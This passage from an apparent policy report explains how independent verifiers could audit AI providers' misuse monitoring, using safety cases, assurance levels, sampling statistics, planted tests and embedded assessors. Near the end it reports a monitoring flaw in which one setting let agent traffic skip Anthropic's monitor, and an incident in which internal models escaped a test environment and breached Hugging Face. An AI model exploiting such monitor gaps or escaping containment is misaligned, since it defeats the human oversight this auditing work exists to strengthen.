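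Compliance reviews could reward weak rules, since a provider that promises to review flags within 30 days will pass more easily than one that promises 24 hours. Publishing the rule next to the result would reduce the incentive to set weak rules. To judge adequacy, outsiders would need to confirm that the company carried out its own checks properly and also test safety claims using their own methods, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a robustness assessment.

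Safety frameworks also leave out a lot of ordinary misuse. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI handles influence operations separately, through its usage rules and misuse investigations. A reviewer who checked only the framework would miss the propaganda and many of the scams in the company's threat reports. A compliance review of malicious-use monitoring would have to include the usage policy and the internal rules for enforcing it.

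### From findings to a judgment of risk

Whether monitoring is adequate depends on how much harm would still occur at the level of performance the verifier found. One way to assess this is with a safety case, which is essentially a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, takes this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. A developer can argue that its model is too weak to enable serious harm. If the model could enable such harm, the developer has to argue that its safeguards, including monitoring, keep the risk low.

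In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute, present such an argument for a hypothetical developer. The developer has to show that its assistant does not raise expected harm above a set threshold. It pays a red team to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long each member takes.

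Bans need a separate test, because red-team members who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. The main red team therefore keeps its accounts. Whenever monitoring would have triggered a ban, the developer tells the affected member and adds time to their score. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. A ban that takes ten minutes to evade adds much less time than one that takes a month.

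An "uplift model" then turns these delays into an estimate of risk. It combines the chance of success after a given amount of work with estimates of how much work attackers are willing to do. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The figures below are invented and based on 100 such people a year.

| Time each person will spend | People | Success without the AI | With the AI, no safeguards | With working safeguards | With safeguards but easily evaded bans |
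|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 70 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Six months | 25 | 0.4% | 4% | 0.8% | 2% |
| Two years | 5 | 4% | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| Expected successful attacks a year | 100 in total | 0.30 | 2.20 | 0.45 | 0.94 |

The developer calculates each total by multiplying the number of people in each row by their chance of success and adding the results. With working safeguards, the AI adds 0.15 attacks a year to the 0.30 expected without it. If the developer's limit is 0.2 additional attacks a year, the model can be released. But if a verifier finds that banned users return easily, the estimated increase rises to 0.64 attacks a year, more than three times the limit, which could reverse the decision to release the model.

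The argument also has to hold after release. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer keeps its safeguards in place, continues to test them, and can correct a rising risk within a set time, such as one month. Evidence of operating effectiveness helps show whether these assumptions hold. A provider can't rely on the calculation if its classifiers can stop running for most of a year without anyone noticing.

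The AI Security Institute's principles describe a more general process. After stating its requirements, a developer lists its safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Outsiders can gather the evidence themselves or assess what the developer has gathered. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that developers need thresholds tied to a level of risk before they can base clear release decisions on these measurements. If reviewers handle 93% of weapons flags on time, for example, developers need a threshold to judge whether that is enough.

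Uplift models rely on uncertain expert judgments. Nobody knows exactly how many people try to build a weapon each year or how long they persist, and a model of novices doesn't describe an intelligence service. The institute presents its safety case as one path among several. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which is about training rather than misuse, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. But even a rough safety case can help a verifier decide what to test first, which in the invented example would be whether banned users can return.

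### How much confidence an audit can give

A verifier who spends two weeks reading company documents may reach the same conclusion as one who spends a year sampling records, but the second deserves more trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. The levels do not measure the quality of the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

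| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor cannot detect | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment in secure access and standard methods |
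| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | That the auditor's continuous checks work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that corrupts those checks or involves several parties; tampered hardware | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in that cryptography | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 |

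Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They very loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

They designed the scale for a company's overall safety and security. The next three paragraphs extend it to malicious-use monitoring.

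At AAL-1, a verifier would read the enforcement rules, interview key staff, send test prompts with the classifiers on and off, and largely accept the company's figures for flags and bans. These checks could expose a missing policy or a classifier that fails basic tests, but they couldn't establish that staff follow the 24-hour rule, because an AAL-1 auditor can't detect gaps between documents and practice. A provider that cited an AAL-1 audit as proof that it stops malicious use would be exaggerating.

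AAL-2 is the lowest level that could support claims about daily operation. The verifier would choose its own samples of flags, bans, declined referrals and appeals, interview reviewers as well as managers, and confirm that the classifiers it tested are the ones in use. But it would have to trust that the company had not tampered with the logs, and it might never find out if a manager had deleted embarrassing flags before the visit.

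At AAL-3, the verifier would have continuing access to every product and relevant record, and software would alert it when a classifier stopped or a threshold changed. The verifier would probably discover a failure like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms much sooner. AAL-4 would add tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams, so that the verifier could rule out serious deception. No assurance level removes the need to measure what the monitoring misses.

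AAL-2 looks like a realistic goal for malicious-use monitoring, since evaluators are already gaining comparable access for other purposes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. OpenAI's announcement of the program mentions monitoring systems, but both pilots concern how its models behave, not how it catches malicious customers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, also recommends starting with internal uses of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. A verifier of malicious-use monitoring could adopt similar arrangements,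 with added protection for users' conversations.

### A model audit conclusion

Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. A verifier of malicious-use monitoring would need the same right, because readers could easily take a narrow finding for a general one. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when the key ones no longer hold. For an invented provider, a conclusion could read:

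> The verifier examined how Example AI monitored its consumer chatbot for weapons misuse from January 1 to June 30, 2027. Staff properly reviewed 186 of 200 randomly chosen flags within 24 hours, so the company did not meet its commitment to review every flag in that time. Bans took effect in all 150 sampled cases, but 9 of 20 testers whom the company banned opened a new account within a week. The verifier has moderate confidence in these findings (AAL-2), assuming the company's logs are complete. It did not examine other kinds of misuse, business customers or services sold through cloud companies. It did not estimate how many offenders the monitoring missed, or judge whether 24 hours is fast enough. These findings no longer apply if the company replaces its classifiers or changes how it checks new accounts.

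## How could a verifier measure what monitoring misses?

Recall is the hardest number to measure because an offender whom monitoring missed leaves no flag, review or decision for a verifier to check. To estimate recall, the verifier has to look for offenders among accounts that nobody suspected.

### Reading accounts that nobody flagged

An invented provider has 10 million accounts, and its classifier has flagged 20,000 of them. The verifier picks 400 of the flagged accounts at random and confirms that 100 belong to offenders. Precision is therefore 25%, and the classifier has caught about 5,000 offenders. The verifier then picks 3,000 of the 9,980,000 unflagged accounts at random and finds no offender among them. (This assumes that the provider has supplied a complete list of accounts and lets the verifier read the sampled conversations.)

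A small sample can produce a recall estimate of 100% when true recall is much lower. Lawyers face this problem when they search millions of documents for the ones that matter to a lawsuit. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a search has found 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a true recall of 25%. If someone checks 100 of the documents the search returned and 100 of those it left behind, the estimate of recall averages 31%. About one time in twenty, the second sample contains no relevant documents, and the estimate is 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search therefore have a reason to keep the sample small, and a provider that measured its own recall would have the same reason.

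A verifier can avoid this error by reporting how many offenders the clean sample could have overlooked. If a share p of the unflagged accounts is malicious, a randomly chosen account is innocent with probability 1 − p, and all n accounts in the sample are innocent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The verifier looks for the largest p at which a clean sample would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

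Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report that an operation has never gone wrong. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can say with 95% confidence only that the risk of death is below 1%.

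For the verifier's 3,000 accounts, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000. Across all 9,980,000 unflagged accounts, that allows up to 9,980 missed offenders, so recall could be as low as 5,000 ÷ 14,980, or 33%. If the verifier checked a larger sample and still found no offenders, this minimum would be much higher.

| Unflagged accounts read, with no offender found | Most offenders missed (95% bound) | Lowest recall | Reading time at ten minutes each |
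|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 9,980 | 33% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 998 | 83% | 5,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 100 | 98% | 50,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 10 | 99.8% | 500,000 hours |

The 25% precision used in these figures is an estimate from a sample of 400, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the classifier may have caught anywhere from about 4,150 to 5,850 offenders. If the true number is 4,150, the 83% in the table becomes 81%. Webber compared several ways of combining the uncertainty of the two samples and recommends simulating many plausible values for each.

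The review in the second row is feasible, since 5,000 hours is about three years of one person's work. Its bound of 998 missed offenders may be good enough for fraud, but it would be far too high for biological weapons. Lowering the bound to about ten takes some 3 million reviews, or about 2.6 million by an exact calculation that allows for the sample being a large part of the whole. At ten minutes each, even 2.6 million reviews would keep more than 200 people busy for a year.

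A sample's margin of error can make a recall estimate sound more precise than it is. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how vendors sell legal search software, objects to describing a random sample of 2,400 documents as having a "margin of error of ±2%". That margin applies to the share of all documents that are relevant, not to recall. For the invented provider, 2% of the unflagged accounts is about 200,000 accounts, forty times the number of offenders the classifier caught, so the provider could truthfully advertise a ±2% audit that gives almost no information about its recall.

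### When the reviewers are wrong

The example so far assumes that reviewers recognize every offender and never accuse an innocent user. If they wrongly label 1 in 1,000 innocent accounts as malicious, they will report about 30 missed offenders in a sample of 30,000 even if there are none. Scaling this up to all unflagged accounts gives an estimate of 9,980 missed offenders, so a classifier that missed nobody would appear to have a recall of 33%.

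Pinterest, the image-sharing service, faced this problem when measuring how often its users see forbidden content. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeler mislabels 0.1% of harmless content as violating, about half of the apparent violations are false. They therefore watch the false-alarm rate at least as closely as the share of violations that the labeler finds. A verifier reading unflagged accounts must be even more careful, because the classifier has already removed many of the offenders and violations are rarer among the accounts that remain.

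One remedy is a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, known as the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here f is the share of innocent accounts that reviewers wrongly label as malicious, and r is the share of offenders they recognize. If reviewers label 36 of the 30,000 accounts as malicious, the measured share is 0.12%. If f is 0.1% and r is 90%, the true share is about 0.022%, which means 2,220 missed offenders and a recall of 69%. But recall depends heavily on f, and would be 60% if f were 0.09% or 82% if f were 0.11%. To measure f that precisely, the verifier would need to test its reviewers on more than 300,000 accounts known to be innocent.

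Having a panel of experts reread the 36 accounts would be simpler. This takes a few days and removes most of the false accusations, but it doesn't catch offenders whom the first reviewer failed to recognize, because nobody rereads the other 29,964 accounts. If reviewers recognize only half of the offenders, a clean sample of 30,000 allows for 1,996 misses instead of 998, and the lower bound on recall falls from 83% to 71%. The verifier can estimate what share of offenders reviewers recognize by secretly adding known cases to the accounts they review.

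Sometimes a verifier has no agreed right answer to measure against. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows this difficulty in another field, mental health. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warned that small differences in method can change the numbers significantly for such rare events. Clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether the model's replies were acceptable. It may be harder to judge whether a stranger means to commit a crime.

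A verifier can show how much such disagreement matters by calculating recall under both a strict and a loose standard. Three experts might all agree that 60 of the 400 flagged accounts are malicious, while at least one of them suspects 160. The classifier would then have caught about 3,000 malicious accounts by the strict standard and 8,000 by the loose one. The verifier would have to apply both standards to the unflagged accounts as well, and publish both results. If recall is similar under both, the disagreement doesn't matter. If it is 80% under one and 40% under the other, the provider and its critics could cite different figures and both be correct.

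AI reviewers could make this review much cheaper. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day, and that each label costs about 95% less than human review. At that speed, reading 3 million accounts is conceivable. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an AI reviewer would wrongly flag about 3,000 users, and people could recheck those in 500 hours. However, an AI reviewer may overlook the same offenders as the provider's classifier, particularly if both come from the same company. The audit would then show excellent recall only because both systems had missed the same people. An account with months of conversation is also much harder to judge than a picture with a caption. It would be safer for the verifier to use a different model from the provider's and to test it on known cases first.

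### Looking where offenders are more likely

The number of reviews needed for a given precision rises as offenders become rarer. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that a simple random sample needs a size of roughly

n = R × (1 − R) ÷ (w² × prevalence)

where R is the recall and w is the standard error that the verifier will accept. At the invented provider, if recall is 83% and about 0.06% of accounts are malicious, an estimate within five percentage points takes around 370,000 reviews. If offenders were ten times rarer, it would take 3.7 million.

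Sampling the flagged and unflagged accounts separately saves some of this work. The verifier can save more by using the classifier's scores, since an account that scored just below the threshold is more likely to be malicious than one that scored near zero. The verifier samples high-scoring accounts at a higher rate, then corrects for this by weighting each sampled account by the number of accounts it represents.

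For example, the verifier could set apart the 100,000 unflagged accounts with the highest scores. It could then review 10,000 of these, so each stands for 10 accounts, and 20,000 of the other 9,880,000, so each stands for 494. If it finds 40 offenders in the first group and none in the second, its best estimate is 400 missed offenders and a recall of 93%. If it had spread the same 30,000 reviews evenly across all the unflagged accounts, it would have reviewed only about 300 high-scoring accounts and probably found one offender.

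Pinterest uses a similar method, with a small minimum weight so that even items with very low scores can be sampled. Its samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn without the scores. In a simulation unrelated to content moderation, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) drew equal samples from ten groups of cases and reweighted the results, which cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

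The method's drawback shows up in the second group. The verifier found no offenders among the 20,000 accounts it sampled there, but by the rule of three, the group could still contain up to 1,482 missed offenders. An evenly spread sample of 30,000 with no offenders would have lowered that limit to 998. Counting the possible 1,482, recall could be as low as 73%. If the verifier had found just one offender in that group, its estimate of the misses would have risen by 494. Dobi and colleagues found a similar limit in simulations. Moderate weighting by score narrowed the margin of error by 46%, but very strong weighting made it almost three times as wide as moderate weighting did.

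Using the provider's own scores to choose which accounts to review is also risky, because it steers reviewers away from the classifier's worst failures, the offenders it scores low. Reweighting keeps the estimate correct on average, but a verifier that draws one sample will usually find none of these offenders. A second signal, such as complaints from victims or links to banned accounts, would help direct reviewers to them.

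Marchant and Rubinstein propose choosing the sample in batches. After each batch, software re-estimates which accounts would be most informative to read next. It also records the probability of selecting each account so that it can reweight the results. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven test cases. It would suit a verifier who doesn't know in advance how far to trust the scores.

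### Planted tests

A verifier can simulate offenders instead of searching for real ones. In a planted test, a tester opens an account, behaves like a particular kind of offender, and records whether the provider flags the account, whether a reviewer judges it correctly, and whether the provider bans it. The verifier knows the right answer in advance and doesn't need to read real users' conversations.

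If the provider detects 90 of 100 planted accounts, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 82% to 95%. This estimate is much more precise than one from 3,000 random reviews, but it applies only to misuse that resembles the tests. It estimates recall only if the planted accounts are representative of real offenders, and nobody has a list of real offenders to sample from.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) argues that benchmark results probably overestimate safety, because misuse is common in a benchmark but rare in real life, and real adversaries can be more inventive than the people who write the tests. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested several specialized misuse-detection products, but found no public evaluation of the main AI companies' in-house monitoring systems, which matter most here.

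A monitor can also perform well on average but miss particular kinds of misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that monitors a model's internal calculations during cyber tasks. At one setting, the probe reduced the estimated share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors in the test, at least one attack succeeded without being flagged. A verifier that tested only the other 72 would have found no failures.

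Planted tests should therefore cover each kind of misuse separately, which takes many tests. If the verifier divides 100 tests equally among ten kinds of misuse, a provider that detects all ten tests of one kind could still have a true detection rate as low as 74% for that kind.

Airport security has long used tests like these. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends undercover testers through checkpoints with simulated weapons and explosives. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a review by Congress's audit office, used about 15,600 tests from 2017 and early 2018 to compare the results of local airport staff with those of headquarters teams running the same scenarios. At checkpoints, the local testers consistently recorded higher detection rates, and the gap exceeded TSA's own limit for reliable data. For checked baggage, the gap was within that limit.

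GAO saw some likely reasons for the gap. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognized tests because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams assembled their own test items, so some items may have been easier to find than others. If a provider's own staff ran the planted tests, similar habits could inflate the results without anyone intending to cheat.

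A different TSA office had better methods, and most of them would carry over to AI monitoring:

- The office told the airport's security director about a test only immediately before it began. At an AI provider, a few people outside the monitoring team would have to know, so that they could stop a referral before the police went looking for an imaginary criminal.
- Its testers had detailed background stories. A planted account would similarly need a plausible history of ordinary use.
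- It tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because news of a test spreads. A verifier could run its accounts over the same few weeks and then pause.
- It decided before testing which results to exclude, such as those from screeners who had already seen the same item. Without such a rule, a provider could argue afterwards that every failure was an unfair test.

The verifier can check whether the tests stayed secret by asking reviewers afterwards to pick out the planted accounts from a mixed set of files. If they do no better than chance, the tests were probably realistic. If reviewers recognize most of the planted accounts, the detection rate is too high to trust.

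TSA's testers also differed in how they chose scenarios. The better office used the agency's formal assessment of threats, while the other relied largely on professional judgment about which procedures screeners tended to get wrong. GAO recommended basing the choice on risk. For an AI provider, the verifier could start from published threat reports, but those describe offenders who got caught, so it would also need scenarios from investigators who know of crimes the provider has never reported.

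Weaknesses found in testing may go unfixed. By September 2018, the TSA had formally resolved none of the nine vulnerabilities that testers had submitted to a new agency process since 2015. Once a provider says it has fixed a problem, a verifier should repeat the failed tests using new accounts that the provider's staff have not seen.

### Comparing the provider's cases with other people's

Victims, police forces, security companies and rival providers sometimes discover offenders independently of the provider. A verifier can use these cases to estimate how many offenders the provider misses, using a method biologists invented to count wild animals. The biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. The share of the second group that is already marked indicates what share of the whole population they caught the first time.

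Suppose that a provider has found 300 accounts involved in a certain kind of fraud. Outside sources have found 60, and 45 of these are among the provider's 300. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the standard formula, in which the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

300 × 60 ÷ 45 = 400

The provider has therefore found 300 of an estimated 400 offenders, a recall of 75%. The 60 outside cases give the same figure directly, since the provider had found 45 of them. With so few cases, the 95% interval for recall is wide, roughly 62% to 85%.

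Public health researchers use the method to check official records. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* compared death certificates with a list of killings by police compiled from news reports to estimate how many deaths neither source had recorded. The researchers could not match 95 of the 1,086 people on the news list to a death record and had to assume that the official system had classified those deaths as accurately as the rest. Matching would be harder for an AI provider, because a fraud victim rarely knows which account wrote the letters. If five of the 15 apparent misses were accounts the provider had banned under other names, recall would be 83% instead of 75%.

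The formula also assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that an offender's chance of appearing on one doesn't depend on being on the other. This assumption often fails. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that independence cannot be tested directly, and describes how a doctor who records a workplace death in Norway may already have heard about it from the authorities whose records supply the other list. AI providers also share leads with police and security companies. An outsider's tip puts an offender on both lists, which enlarges the overlap and makes the provider's recall look better than it is.

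The verifier can remove some of this bias by counting an offender as found only if the provider flagged the account before receiving outside information. By that rule, the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second ChatGPT account would count as a miss, because OpenAI found it only after her name became public.

Even sources that never communicate can find the same people, because some offenders are easier to catch than others. In an invented case with 600 fraudsters, 300 are careless and 300 are careful. The provider finds 270 of the careless ones and 30 of the careful ones, so its true recall is 50%. Outside sources find 49 careless fraudsters and 11 careful ones. On average, about 45 of these 60 will also be on the provider's list, so the method again gives an estimated total of 400 and a recall of 75%. That total leaves out 200 fraudsters, nearly all of them careful.

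Dependence between sources can also make a provider seem worse than it is. If the provider bans fraudsters before they contact anyone, there are no victims to report them, so outside sources will mostly find the ones who got through, and the overlap will be small. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* confirms that dependence can cause errors in either direction and recommends using at least three sources so researchers can examine how the lists depend on each other. Only one of the studies it reviewed had used three.

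One reliable way to make the second source independent is to choose it at random. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this for cancer patients in Atlanta in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*. Existing reports, which contained some errors, flagged patients whose cancer might have returned. The researchers drew a random sample of 200 patients and had specialists read their medical records. They used the sample to estimate how many of the existing flags were right and how many cases the flags missed. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) extends this design and covers sources that record only positive results, as a list of banned accounts does.

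For an AI provider, this is essentially the random sample of unflagged accounts described earlier. A sample of 200 can be useful for a fairly common event such as the return of a cancer, but malicious accounts are much rarer, so a verifier would need to review tens of thousands. Outside cases are most useful for showing what kinds of offenders the monitoring misses. A verifier can use the 15 fraudsters the provider overlooked to decide which planted tests to write next.

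### After the audit

Recall can fall soon after a verifier measures it if the provider changes its system or offenders change their methods. The measuring tools can change too. Dobi and colleagues warn that an AI labeler may behave differently after its developer updates it, so they keep testing theirs against human judgments. When Pinterest changes the scores that guide its sampling, it also runs the old and new versions side by side to check that they give the same result.

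A verifier could spread its 30,000 reviews over a year, at 2,500 a month. Each month's sample would be too small to measure recall, since even a sample with no missed offenders would allow for about 12,000 overall. But it would give some warning if detection collapsed. If the number of missed offenders rose to 10,000, the monthly sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one. If it rose only to 2,000, the chance would be 39%.

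Planted tests detect a sudden drop more efficiently. If the provider normally catches 90% of them, the verifier could run 20 a month and investigate whenever the provider catches fewer than 15. This would raise a false alarm about one month in a hundred. If the true rate fell to 50%, the verifier would notice within the month about 98% of the time. The verifier would have to keep changing the scenarios, or the provider might simply become good at detecting the tests.

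### Audits that adapt as they go

If two planted tests of one kind fail, it makes sense for an auditor to try more of that kind and to stop once the problem is clear. Conventional statistical methods are not valid for this approach, because their error rates hold only if the auditor fixes the sample in advance. An auditor who recalculates after every test and stops as soon as the result looks significant will eventually report a failure even in a good system.

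*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives auditors a way to estimate how much of a company's reported money is misstated. The method produces a new confidence interval after each transaction checked and guarantees that the chance that any of these intervals misses the true value stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%, so the auditor can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough. An AI system's scores can guide which transactions are sampled. If the scores turn out to be uninformative, the method gradually stops relying on them, which matters because nobody knows in advance how accurate an AI system will be on a new company or year. A verifier could use the same approach to decide when it has read enough unflagged accounts.

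*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) treats the search for weak spots as a series of bets against the claim that the system performs well enough on every sizable group of cases. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money. If the claim is true, no betting strategy can be expected to make a profit, and the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. If the money does grow that much, the auditor can reject the claim with the usual 5% risk of error, no matter how it chose its tests or when it stopped.

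For instance, a provider might claim to detect at least 90% of every common kind of misuse. The auditor suspects that the rate for one kind is only 60%, and bets accordingly. Each detected test multiplies the auditor's money by 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two thirds, and each missed test multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or four. After six detections and four misses, the auditor has (2/3)⁶ × 4⁴, or about 22 units. This exceeds 20, so the auditor can reject the claim after only ten tests.

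In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues reached some conclusions with as few as 20 observations. One experiment tested software that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from medical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the less accurate ones. The researchers haven't tried the method on malicious-use monitoring, where each observation could take weeks.

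An adaptive search of this kind can't estimate recall, because it focuses on the hardest cases. A provider that detects 60% of an auditor's chosen tests may detect 95% of ordinary fraud. The verifier would still need a random sample, or a fixed set of planted tests, to estimate typical performance.

A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure. Zhou and colleagues found that auditors with poor strategies often passed systems that had real defects. Their experiments looked only for weaknesses affecting at least 5% of cases. A verifier who used the same threshold could pass a provider that missed nearly all spies, if spies were 1% of its offenders. A provider that passes such an audit should have to publish what the auditor tried, at least in general terms, so that readers can judge how thorough the audit was.

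## How could a verifier see the evidence without exposing users or safeguards?

To judge how well monitoring works, a verifier needs real conversations, the decisions staff made about them, and the scores at which classifiers flag a conversation. But the provider must protect users' privacy and keep its detection methods from offenders. For example, a conversation in which a fraudster evaded the classifier reveals a weakness, but it may also name a victim, and other fraudsters would learn from it which wording worked.

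A verifier can read much more evidence than it publishes or takes away. The arrangements below differ mainly in where the verifier reads the evidence and what leaves the company.

| Arrangement | What the verifier sees | What it can prove | Maturity | How a dishonest company could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate figures with the code that produced them | Totals and definitions | What each total counts | Usable now | Run the code on edited data |
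| Queries run by company staff while the verifier watches | Answers to the verifier's own questions | What the database on the screen contains | Usable now | Connect the screen to a doctored copy |
| Redacted samples | Conversations without identifying details | Whether many of the decisions fit the policy | Usable now, but slow to prepare | Remove the details that reveal a mistake |
| On-site reading by cleared staff | Whole files, including reviewers' notes | Whether individual decisions were right | Routine in bank inspections | Withhold files |
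| Assessors inside the company for months | Files, live systems, staff and meetings | How the work is really done, and how it changes | Short pilots in 2026, on other subjects | Move sensitive discussions elsewhere |
| Analysis by an AI system that returns only approved findings | Summaries and counts | Patterns across many accounts | Piloted in 2026 on usage data | Control the AI's instructions, or block bad news |
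| Secure computing environment | The output of agreed code | Which code ran | Hardware on sale, little used for this | Supply incomplete data |
| Cryptographic records | Digital fingerprints of log entries | That nobody changed the log after a given time | Mature in other fields | Leave entries out beforehand |

The arrangements are in order of increasing intrusiveness, from aggregate figures to assessors inside the company. The other three are technical methods that a verifier can combine with any of these arrangements.

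### From totals to whole files

A provider can supply the code that calculates a total along with the total itself without reducing users' privacy. If the provider reports that staff reviewed 97% of flags within 24 hours, the code shows when the 24 hours began and which flags the count left out. The code would also show whether Anthropic began counting more kinds of bans when it changed the description of its ban totals.

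When company staff run the queries, the verifier should choose its questions on the day, because the company can prepare for questions it sees in advance. To check that the database is live, a tester elsewhere could send a message that triggers a flag while the verifier waits for the flag to appear on screen.

Redaction protects users but can remove evidence. If a fraudster writes a letter posing as a law firm, the firm's name may be what reveals the fraud, and a reader who can't see the name can't tell the letter from honest work. The company usually does the redacting, so the verifier should compare a few randomly chosen redacted files with the originals.

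On-site reading avoids this problem, and other fields have rules for it that would suit an AI provider. According to GovAI, European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In US patent cases, one side's experts may read the other side's source code on secured computers, but they can't take copies and every inspection is logged. The same rules could protect a classifier's thresholds. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest admitting only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

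A verifier's notes could end up in court, so they should contain case numbers and verdicts but no quotations from users. GovAI mentions a similar case, in which a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, GovAI proposed that AI developers give outside assessors "employee-like access" to their systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's own offices. It argued mainly that some weaknesses are almost impossible to find from outside, and that developers can control sensitive information better on their own premises than over the internet.

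The first pilot supports this argument. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic so that the monitoring skipped it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitoring also missed all calls from agents to their subagents. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours of METR finding it. Reading the monitoring policy would probably not have revealed either problem.

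A later visit showed that assessors can work inside a company and still lack access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, went to OpenAI after its internal models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The visit was planned for two days but lasted six. The assessors could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run.

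GovAI recommends that assessors maintain a continuous presence at the company, with the same access as its own risk staff, and that the company give a reason whenever it refuses a request. The assessors would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavorable, and the assessors would disclose whether the redactions affected their conclusions. If the company left serious problems unresolved, the assessors would report them to its board or another oversight body.

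The proposal concerns risks from a company's internal use of AI, and its list of other possible applications does not include catching malicious customers. Its questions about monitoring still apply easily, since assessors would ask whether the monitoring covers all the traffic, flags the right cases and gets them to a reviewer in time. Its access rules apply less well, because customers have a claim to privacy that a company's own AI agents do not. A sensible compromise would give assessors standing access to systems and decisions, but require them to record a reason each time they open a conversation.

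### Protecting the model and protecting the user

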